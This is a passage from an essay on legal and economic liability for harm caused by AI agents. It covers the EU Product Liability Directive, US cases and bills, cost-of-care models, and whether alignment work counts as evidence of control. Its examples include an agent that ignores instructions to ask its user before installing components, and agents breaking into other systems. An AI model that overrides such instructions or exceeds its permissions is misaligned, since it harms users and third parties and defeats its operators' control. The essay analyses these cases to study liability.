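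Now suppose the hub maker had told the agent to install only certified components and to ask Marta first. Because of a flaw in its training, the model tends to ignore such instructions when it meets an obstacle. The model is then a defective component, and its developer is liable as well as the hub maker. Marta's daughter can recover the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the defect is due to the hub's design or to the hub maker's instructions to the developer, for example if the hub maker had asked for a model that never interrupts its users.

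Whichever company pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. But if the model's developer was a small enterprise when it first sold the model, the hub maker may have validly agreed not to recover money from it. This exception doesn't cover large AI developers.

In another version, Marta rents her flat. Her landlord, a company with 400 flats, bought the hubs and retrained the agent on its maintenance records to keep repair costs down. The agent learned to buy the cheapest component it could find. Under Article 8, a company counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

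Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. If they don't, a change counts as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The landlord's retraining probably meets this test. Setting a monthly repair budget probably doesn't, because any hub maker would expect customers to do that. The landlord could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the agent that the retraining didn't affect.

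In this version, the hub maker can argue that its agent was safe until the landlord retrained it. But it loses that defence if it sold the retraining as a service or agreed to it, because the modification was then within its control. The landlord might then not count as a manufacturer, because Article 8 covers only modifications outside the original manufacturer's control. In that case, Marta's daughter would have to rely on negligence or other national law to sue the landlord. A developer that offers customers retraining tools may therefore be accepting liability for how customers use them.

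### What the injured person must prove

Marta's daughter must prove that the product was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Her family does not know why the agent chose that supplier, but under Article 9, once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the hub maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the hub maker to present this evidence in a form people can understand. The hub maker can request evidence too, such as the family's messages to the agent.

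Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if there was an obvious malfunction. The European Parliament and Council give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. They also treat a product's lack of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules.

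If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. Proof may count as excessively difficult if the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, and she doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The difficulty of seeing inside an AI system, which worried some of IMDA's working group, can therefore help the claimant.

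### Late national laws

EU countries have to write a directive into national law, and many are late with this one. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists three countries that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

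People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and a country that misses the deadline may have to compensate people who suffer losses as a result.

The Directive mostly prevents countries from adopting stricter or weaker rules, but it lets them restrict the development risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. If nobody could have discovered the flaw in Marta's hub, her daughter might win in Finland but lose in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose a looser test for when proof is too difficult, and that test may conflict with the Directive.

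The 1985 law still governs older products, but some older agents may come under the new rules because the Directive treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. The modification also restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which the manufacturer has to pay, but the Directive already treats injuries caused by an AI agent in much the same way.

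Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development would add more. The Directive doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, so the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably fall outside it. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation.

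### *Garcia* and the AI LEAD Act

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts there have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important exception. Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide in 2024.

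The company argued that its app was a service and that the characters' words were protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

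Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas resembles the EU's distinction between software and information. Her distinction should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots. If an agent installs dangerous boiler software, the claim concerns what the agent did, not an idea it expressed.

Congress could settle the question by passing the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about its product. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill covers financial and reputational harm, which the EU Directive excludes. It is unclear whether a company such as PocketOS could sue, because the bill lists individuals and government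 lawyers, but not businesses, among those who may bring a case.

The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" and the choice of training data. So a developer couldn't argue that a behaviour fell outside the design just because nobody planned it. But a claimant alleging careless design would normally still have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

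Herbosch would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design. This would make claims easier, because American courts usually impose strict liability for manufacturing defects without requiring proof of an alternative design. The classification makes sense if a supplier mislabels thousands of medical scans by mistake. It is less convincing if the developer deliberately chose a narrow set of scans, because the resulting flaw is part of the intended design.

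The bill's rules for deployers differ sharply from the EU's. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case at the deployer's request, provided the developer was also a party and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

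This releases the deployer, at least from the federal claim. Suppose the cardiac patient's family sued both the hospital and the developer under the bill. The hospital could leave the case even if it had carelessly given the agent too much freedom, as long as it had used the agent as the developer intended. That seems a weakness in the bill, because the hospital, not the developer, controlled the agent's permissions. The family might still be able to sue the hospital for negligence under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict and allows states to provide stronger protection.

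### When several companies' agents act together

A claimant normally has to identify the product that failed. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that this becomes very difficult when one agent divides a job among others built by different companies. Suppose Marta's hub uses one company's agent to diagnose the boiler and another's to buy the software. The diagnostic agent reports the right fault, but the buying agent misreads the report and orders software for a different boiler. Each agent might have worked well with other agents.

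American courts have rules for defective components, but Srinivasan points out that these rules assume the manufacturer chose the parts beforehand. Here the hub's agent chose its partners while running, and nobody at the hub's maker knew which ones it would use. California's AB 316 would stop the companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it wouldn't establish whose agent caused the injury. If nobody recorded what the agents sent each other, Marta's daughter may be unable to prove whose agent was at fault, and a court would have no basis for dividing the fault.

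Under the EU Directive, if several companies are liable, each owes the full amount, so the injured girl doesn't have to work out their shares. But she must first show that a particular company's product was likely to be defective, and each company can say that the mistake was probably in someone else's product. An order to disclose logs won't help if nobody kept any, and the presumption based on missing logs applies only if another law required them.

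Srinivasan would require companies to log every handoff between agents and to give each agent a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. One of the suggested rules for dividing liability would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent, in Marta's case the hub maker, is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This could be harsh if the hub maker's agent chose sensible partners and passed on accurate information, but the hub maker could use its logs to show that, which would give it a good reason to keep them.

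## How liability rules change spending on safety: a worked example

Liability rules decide who pays after an accident, so they affect how much companies spend on preventing one. Two ideas from the economics of accidents help predict what an AI agent's developer and deployer would spend under different rules.

Under the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, if either of two parties could prevent an accident, the one that could do so at lower cost should be liable. Suppose an agent might email a confidential file to a stranger. If the deployer could block this with a $100 setting, but the developer would have to retrain its model, the deployer should be liable.

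As Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, this reasoning assumes that either party's precaution is enough by itself. Shavell's own model drops that assumption. Both parties can reduce the risk, and the best rule is the one with the lowest total cost:

x + y + p(x, y)h

Here x and y are what the two parties spend on care, h is the harm from an accident, and p is the probability of an accident, which falls as either party spends more. In Shavell's version the second party is the victim, such as a pedestrian who can look before crossing. The same formula works if the second party is a deployer and the victim is an outsider who cannot prevent the accident.

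### A developer, a deployer and an injured visitor

Suppose a building manager, the deployer, uses an AI agent to run the heating and lifts in an office block. Each year the agent has a 10% chance of making a mistake that injures a visitor and causes $1,000,000 of harm. The developer can spend $20,000 a year on extra safety training, which halves that chance. The building manager can spend $10,000 a year to have an engineer approve unusual commands, which halves it again. These figures are invented.

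| Who takes care | Cost of care | Probability of an accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Deployer only | $10,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 2.5% | $25,000 | $55,000 |

The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider, because its precaution is as effective as the developer's and costs half as much. Both precautions are still worth taking, because once the engineer is in place, the developer's $20,000 precaution prevents another $25,000 of expected harm.

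We assume for now that each company knows these figures, cares only about its own costs, can pay any judgment, and can't see or influence what the other does.

If the deployer bears the whole loss, the developer has no reason to spend anything. The deployer can do nothing and expect to pay $100,000, or hire the engineer and expect to pay $60,000 in total, so it hires the engineer. If the developer bears the whole loss, the deployer does nothing and the developer pays for the training, because it then expects to pay $70,000 in total instead of $100,000. Total expected cost is $10,000 higher than when the deployer was liable.

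Splitting the loss equally leads to the same result as making the deployer liable for everything. The deployer hires the engineer, who costs $10,000 and reduces the deployer's expected liability by at least $12,500, whatever the developer does. With the engineer in place, the training would reduce the expected loss by a further $25,000. The developer would save only half of that, $12,500, so it skips the training, which costs $20,000.

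No other split works either, because the shares required add up to 120%. With the engineer in place, the training pays for itself only if the developer bears at least 80% of the loss. With the training in place, the engineer pays for itself only if the deployer bears at least 40%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from Shavell's work that a party that bears none of a loss will invest too little in preventing it. That is right, and in this example even a party that bears half the loss invests too little.

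Companies also can't be sure of their share in advance. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, one participant gave an AI system 35% of the fault for deleting files, but added that it could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it. A real court would have to assign that 35% to somebody else.

### A rule that makes both companies careful

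Now suppose the developer is strictly liable unless the deployer was careless, in which case the deployer pays everything. Hiring the engineer costs the deployer $10,000 and frees it from liability. Without the engineer, it would expect to pay at least $50,000, so it hires the engineer. The developer then bears the whole remaining loss. It expects to pay $50,000 if it skips the training and $45,000 in total if it doesn't, so it provides the training.

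This rule works because each company faces the full loss when it decides whether to take care, which no percentage split can achieve. It adapts a rule in Shavell's survey, under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless.

Shavell shows that several other rules also make both parties careful, provided that courts set the required level of care correctly. Under one such rule, the developer pays for an accident only if it skipped the training, and the deployer pays otherwise. The choice between these two rules depends partly on whose care a court can judge. A court can probably find out more easily whether an engineer had to approve unusual commands than whether a developer trained its model well enough. This is a reason to hold the developer strictly liable and examine only the deployer's conduct. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never notice, because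 the developer benefits from anything that prevents accidents.

Someone must also bear the loss that remains when everyone has been careful. Suppose the agent saves the building manager $40,000 a year. Since the total cost is at least $55,000, nobody should use the agent. But if companies are liable only for carelessness, they pay $30,000 between them for care, the visitor bears the remaining $25,000 of expected harm, and using the agent looks profitable. In Shavell's terms, a negligence rule can lead companies to take the right level of care but do too much of the activity.

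### Rewarding companies for failing to control

Kolt warns against applying agency law naively to AI agents, and quotes an argument by the legal scholar Matthew Oliver. If a person's liability for an agent depends on how much they control it, more autonomy means less liability. Companies could therefore "avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

The same can happen to developers. Suppose courts treat the extra training as proof that the developer controls the agent. If the developer provides the training, it is liable for any accident, and if it doesn't, the deployer is liable. A developer that provides the training would pay $20,000 for it and expect to pay another $50,000 in damages, because the deployer would no longer have a reason to hire the engineer. A developer that drops the training would pay nothing, so it would drop the training even if the training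 were free.

The deployer is now liable and hires the engineer, so the total cost is $60,000. The outcome would be much worse if the deployer could also avoid liability, for instance by arguing that it didn't control the agent either. Then nobody would take precautions, and the visitor would bear the expected loss of $100,000.

| Who is liable | Who takes care | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
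| Deployer | Deployer | $60,000 |
| Developer | Developer | $70,000 |
| Each for half | Deployer | $60,000 |
| Developer, unless the deployer was careless | Both | $55,000 |
| Developer if it provides the training, otherwise the deployer | Deployer | $60,000 |
| Developer if it provides the training, otherwise nobody | Nobody | $100,000 |

A real court would be more likely to treat the training as one sign of control among several and increase the developer's share of the loss. This can still discourage training. Suppose the developer would bear 30% of the loss without the training and 60% with it. The training halves the probability of an accident but doubles the developer's share, so spending $20,000 on it does not reduce the developer's expected liability.

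The problem comes from basing liability on the control a company exercises. If liability depends instead on the control it could have exercised, a developer can't reduce its liability by dropping the training, because it could have provided it. Kolt proposes a similar approach that considers each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it, using evidence such as its access to safety tests and its power to change the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act through people's online accounts, also suggests holding responsible whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk, although its economic model doesn't establish that one rule is best.

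Much existing law already works this way, including the right-to-control test in American agency law and the EU's rule on manufacturers that can update their products. Oliver's objection therefore has less force against these rules than against a rule about control in practice. But a company could still give up the ability to control the agent, for example by selling one it cannot update.

### Deployers who can see and pay for safety

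In the example so far, the two companies never discuss safety. Suppose instead that they do, that the deployer bears the whole loss, and that it can tell whether the developer has provided the extra training. With the engineer in place, the training would cost the developer $20,000 and reduce the deployer's expected liability by $25,000. If the deployer pays an extra $22,000 for the safer agent, both companies gain, and both take care even though only one is liable.

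Tsoy (2026) reaches a similar result more formally in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's economic model, a regulator can divide existing liability between the provider of an AI model and the firms that use it without changing anyone's safety spending or profits. Only the fees change, because the provider charges the firms more to cover its share.

If this held generally, it would hardly matter for safety which company was liable. But Tsoy's result requires the two sides to bargain over the downstream firm's safety spending as well as the fee, so each must be able to check what the other does. A building manager would find this hard. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model for the places where harm occurs. A deployer that can't tell a well-trained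 agent from a badly trained one won't pay more for the better one, so the developer will again have no reason to provide the training.

Bargaining can also undo the harm done by a rule that makes the developer liable only if it provides the training, as long as one of the two companies always pays for accidents. Together they save $5,000 if both take care, so they can agree on a price that shares the saving. If nobody pays unless the developer provides the training, bargaining doesn't help, because the companies' cheapest option together is to do nothing and the visitor isn't part of the negotiation.

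### One improvement for a thousand deployers

A developer rarely trains a model for a single building. Suppose a thousand building managers use the same agent, and a training improvement that costs $5 million a year halves the probability of an accident in each building. The cost is $5,000 per building, half the price of an engineer, so the developer is now the cheapest cost avoider.

An equal split of the losses now gives the developer reason to make the improvement and each deployer reason to keep its engineer. If every deployer has hired an engineer, the improvement prevents $25 million of expected harm a year. The developer's half is $12.5 million, well above the cost of the improvement. The improvement pays for itself as long as the developer bears at least 20% of the losses.

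Making deployers bear all the liability becomes a much worse rule when there are many buildings. The rule wasted $5,000 a year with one building, but it wastes $20 million with a thousand, because each deployer hires an engineer and nobody improves the model. No deployer will pay $5 million for an improvement that saves it $25,000, even though the improvement would be worth the price to all of them together.

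The developer could solve this by charging each deployer a little more, but the higher fees may not capture enough of the benefit. If they recovered only a tenth of the $25 million, the developer would lose money on the improvement. Tsoy finds the same problem in a market where one provider negotiates separately with each firm. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety, but the separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

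*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar situation among deployers. A deployer that checks an agent's work pays the full cost, but others benefit from the precedents, tools and knowledge this produces. The paper concludes that deployers will check too little whenever they bear only part of the harm from errors.

The control-based rule also does more harm at larger scale, because the training it penalises is more valuable there. A developer that became liable for every building by improving its model would take on $50 million a year in expected damages, on top of the $5 million cost of the improvement. That would give it a strong reason not to improve the model.

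### When the harm exceeds a company's assets

The example also assumed that the liable company could pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses companies that can't. A company with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It may therefore take too little care. It may also take on an activity it should have avoided. For example, a utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

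In the single-building example, suppose the developer is strictly liable and the deployer has hired the engineer. The training reduces the chance of an accident from 5% to 2.5%. If the developer has $1 million, this lowers its expected liability by $25,000, which is more than the training's $20,000 cost. If the developer has only $700,000, the saving is $17,500, so it stops providing the training. The developer breaks even when it has $800,000.

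Under a negligence rule, the critical level would be lower. Training would free the developer from liability completely, so it would remove the whole 5% chance of losing its assets rather than half of it. That is worth at least $20,000 to any developer with assets of $400,000 or more. Shavell shows that, in general, limited assets weaken the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. This result counts against the strict-liability bills in Congress, at least if their sponsors are mainly worried about disasters that no company could pay for.

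Limited assets also affect whether the developer or the deployer should be liable. A building manager with $150,000 would not hire the engineer even if it were liable for everything, because the engineer would save it only $7,500. If many deployers have so few assets, holding them solely liable achieves little, and there is a strong case for holding a richer developer liable too. Kolt's proposal to consider each party's resources would account for this.

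But Kolt also describes how a liability rule can shift work to companies with less money. Agency law requires more care from people with special skills, and a similar rule for AI could hold a specialised agent to a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Well-resourced developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to poorer companies, whose products could be less safe.

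Very large developers can also run out of money, because the same flaw may affect all their customers at once. If the agent's thousand buildings all had accidents in the same week, the harm would be $1 billion. Compulsory insurance can help, but Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that it tends to improve care only where insurers can observe how careful a company is.

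### Can safety rules for deployers backfire?

Economists have also modelled what happens when a regulator, rather than a court, puts pressure on one company in the chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum safety standard can make the final product less safe.

In the model, a developer creates a general-purpose AI system and a downstream firm adapts it. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to some level, and the firm can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs it more than the last. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share in proportions fixed beforehand.

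Suppose the developer and the firm share revenue equally, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the firm adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. If the developer did nothing, the firm would still add only 0.25, and the developer's revenue would fall.

Now a regulator requires the firm, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the firm must meet the standard alone and still makes a tiny profit. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. A weaker minimum of 0.4 reduces final safety further, to 0.4, because the developer again stops investing. A minimum of 0.3 has no effect, because the developer prefers to keep investing.

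Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost functions, there is always some weak standard for the downstream firm that backfires, unless one company takes all the revenue. But if the developer must reach 0.5 and the firm must reach 1, final safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the standards provide that assurance.

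This is a useful warning about putting all the pressure on deployers, but it isn't direct evidence about liability. The model includes minimum standards but no damages or injured people, and its companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. In the building example, a developer that isn't liable and can't charge for safety never invests in it, so a weak rule has no investment to discourage.

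The result also depends on how the companies share money. Tsoy's newer model has one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. In this model, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces safety. When the provider invests more, the firms cut back, but never by enough to lower the total. According to Tsoy, the results differ because the earlier model used a simple cost function and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

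The timing of the bargaining probably matters here. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their shares before anyone invests, so the developer gains nothing by making compliance cheaper for the deployer. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so a provider that saves its customers money can charge them more. Which analysis fits better therefore depends on whether deployers can recognise a safer AI model and pay extra for it.

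Tsoy's more reassuring result also has limits. The model assumes downstream firms are alike and regulators enforce standards perfectly. It covers ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. Very strict standards can also make AI unprofitable, so that firms stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models liability in a game between a company that designs a medical AI tool and a doctor who decides whether to rely on it. If the tool works less well for disadvantaged patients and relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for one of them, the doctor is liable. Doctors can rely on the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because their liability also changes how the company designs the tool. At some levels of liability,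 doctors stop using the tool for disadvantaged patients, whom the rule was meant to protect, but keep using it for others.

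## When alignment work counts as evidence of control

In the office building example, basing liability on the control a company exercised discouraged safety training. American courts created a similar problem for online services in the 1990s. Those cases help show how much this problem could affect real alignment work, meaning training, testing, monitoring and correcting an AI system so that it does what its developers and users intend.

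### CompuServe and Prodigy

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, but a distributor such as a bookshop is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

CompuServe gave its subscribers access to thousands of publications, including Rumorville, a newsletter about broadcast journalism. A competitor of Rumorville sued CompuServe because the newsletter had allegedly called it a "new start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reprinted in Seltzer's *Software & Internet Law*, a federal court compared CompuServe's service to a library. Rumorville's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor with no reason to know about the libel,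 and CompuServe won without a trial.

Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It published content guidelines, used software to screen every post for offensive language, and gave "Board Leaders" the power to delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on its Money Talk board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed criminal fraud. The firm sued Prodigy, which pointed out that it received 60,000 messages a day and couldn't check them all by hand.

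In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a trial-level decision of the Supreme Court of New York, Justice Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed that bulletin boards should generally have the same status as bookshops and libraries, but thought Prodigy had changed its position through its "own policies, technology and staffing decisions". He also approved of an earlier case, *Auvil v. CBS*, in which local television stations were not liable for a network programme, although they had the contractual right, time and equipment to censor it. So Prodigy was liable because it had used its control, which the stations had not done.

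Ain acknowledged the fear that online services would respond to his ruling by giving up moderation, but replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. That was possible, but the ruling still made moderation more expensive than doing nothing.

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, which provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. One of its specific purposes was to overrule *Prodigy*, according to the legislators' report, which Goldman reproduces in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*. The legislators thought such decisions discouraged companies from helping parents control what their children saw online.

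### How far the comparison goes

Most of what made Prodigy liable has a counterpart at an AI company. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, train them to refuse some requests, and watch for misuse. They also advertise this work, as Cursor did with its guardrails.

But CompuServe had a safe position that AI developers lack, because a service that moderated nothing was only passing on other people's writing. A developer that drops its safety training has still trained the model, so it can't plausibly claim that somebody else produced the output. Even a company that releases a model for anyone to download, and can't monitor it afterward, made the choices that shaped it.

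The legal question is usually different too. In *Prodigy*, almost everything depended on whether the company was a publisher or a distributor. Most people injured by an AI agent would sue for negligence or over a defective product, and safety work helps a developer defend itself against either claim. Safety work is more likely to count against a developer, as evidence of control, where a court considers control before care. A court may do this when deciding whether a supplier is a joint controller of personal data or an employer's legal agent.

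Section 230 probably wouldn't protect a developer in these cases. It covers information provided by "another information content provider", and a model's output is at least partly the developer's own. It also protects only publishing, which doesn't include deleting a customer's database.

### Five practices, read two ways

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their models should behave. A regulator could treat these documents as evidence of control, and data protection law offers some support for this. *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?* (Duhs, 2026) discusses *IAB Europe* (2024), in which the EU's Court of Justice found that an organisation could be a joint controller because it wrote rules for others to follow when handling personal data. However, those rules told other organisations what to do, so they resemble a developer's usage policy for its customers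 more closely than a document about a model's character.

In a negligence case, published rules show that the developer thought about a danger, but they also give the claimant a standard for judging the developer's conduct. If the rules require an agent to ask before deleting files and it often doesn't, the developer will have to explain why it released the agent anyway. For most claims, published rules will probably matter more as evidence about care than about control, and they may well help the claimant.

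Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, adds little to the evidence of control, because nobody doubts that a developer can shape its own model. The training is much better evidence of care, because a court can compare it with what competitors do. It also suggests that the developer knew about the danger. A company that trains its model to refuse requests to hack can't easily deny knowing that the model can hack, which would matter under the Hawley-Murphy bill. But after the break-ins of 2026, few developers could deny that anyway, so the benefit of the training should outweigh this drawback.

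Monitoring is harder to judge. A developer that reviews how customers use its agents can notice an agent breaking into other companies' systems and stop it, which is strong evidence of care. But the reviewers seem rather like Prodigy's Board Leaders, and what they see may give the developer reason to know about a problem, which would have made even CompuServe liable. Under European data protection law, a developer that reads customers' data for its own safety purposes, rather than on the customers' instructions, is probably a controller for that review.

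Negligence law makes ignorance less attractive because a company can be liable for what it should have known, but only if the court thinks a reasonable company would have looked. A large developer whose competitors all monitor their models would have trouble defending a decision not to, so the care effect is probably stronger for it. A small company that builds agents for dentists may face no such industry custom, and its lawyer might reasonably tell it that reviewing customers' conversations creates more risk than it removes. Liability seems more likely to discourage monitoring than any of the other four practices.

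In the EU, updating an AI agent after release strongly supports treating the developer as in control of it. A developer can't avoid this by leaving a known flaw alone, because the ability to update is enough to count as control. In the United States, an update is mainly evidence of how careful the developer was. Fixing a flaw quickly looks responsible, but it may also look like an admission that the old version was unsafe.

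Activity logs are weak evidence of control, because a developer can record what an agent does without directing it. They are better evidence of care, and a careful developer may need them to prove that a deployer changed the agent's permissions. But logs also record the developer's own mistakes. American courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to create them. Unless a statute requires logs, a company that expects them to hurt its case has a reason to keep few.

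### Contracts that keep control and limit liability

Developers can do safety work and still keep their liability low if they can make their customers bear the losses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version online in late November 2026, limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. A business that had paid $24,000 over the year could recover at most that amount from Anthropic, even if an agent running on Anthropic's model caused a loss of $1 million.

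Anthropic also indemnifies its customers, but only against claims that its service infringes somebody's intellectual property. Customers must indemnify Anthropic against claims over the data they provide or over uses that break its policies. Customers decide when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions" that Claude takes for them.

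What appears to be an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* has a similar cap, although it doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build with its models, with no exception for harm that the model itself caused. Merchants that send OpenAI their product listings get even less protection, because OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its total liability at $1,000.

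These contracts leave the developer plenty of control. Anthropic can ask a customer how it uses the service and suspend it for breaking the usage policy. Both companies also promise not to train models on business customers' data. That promise helps them remain processors under data protection law, but customers would want it for confidentiality anyway, so it isn't clear evidence that the companies gave up control to avoid liability.

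Prodigy's contract with each Board Leader similarly stated that the leader was not its agent, was "solely responsible" for everything he or she did, and would indemnify Prodigy. Ain still held that the leader of Money Talk was Prodigy's legal agent, because Prodigy directed his work. An AI developer's terms likewise can't bind a stranger whom the AI agent injures.

### Insurers are writing exclusions

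A deployer's ordinary business insurance is now less certain to pay if an AI agent injures somebody. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. The broker Gallagher told Insurance News that the exclusions had begun to appear in policies. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of cover, including policies that protect directors or cover professional mistakes.

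LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026) reports that by July, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

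A few insurers already sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. This helps if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but not necessarily if it makes a single disastrous mistake while its overall accuracy stays the same. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. This could reward alignment work directly if the audits can distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones.

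### Does liability change what companies do?

No study appears to have measured how liability affects spending on alignment. No AI developer is widely known to have dropped a safeguard because it made the company appear to be in control, but a company that did this on legal advice would be unlikely to announce it.

The changes companies have announced mostly go the other way. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while it was defending *Garcia* and other lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about a month after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it. Both companies were also facing regulators and bad publicity, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. Publicity alone can prompt a change. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how Amazon quickly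 updated Alexa after it suggested that a child touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug.

The nearest systematic evidence comes from medical devices. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek began to break up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did several other suppliers.

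*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses this episode to study the effect of liability on suppliers. It compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits, to see whether the lawsuits had also affected other implants. After 1990, patenting of these other implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials did not fall noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

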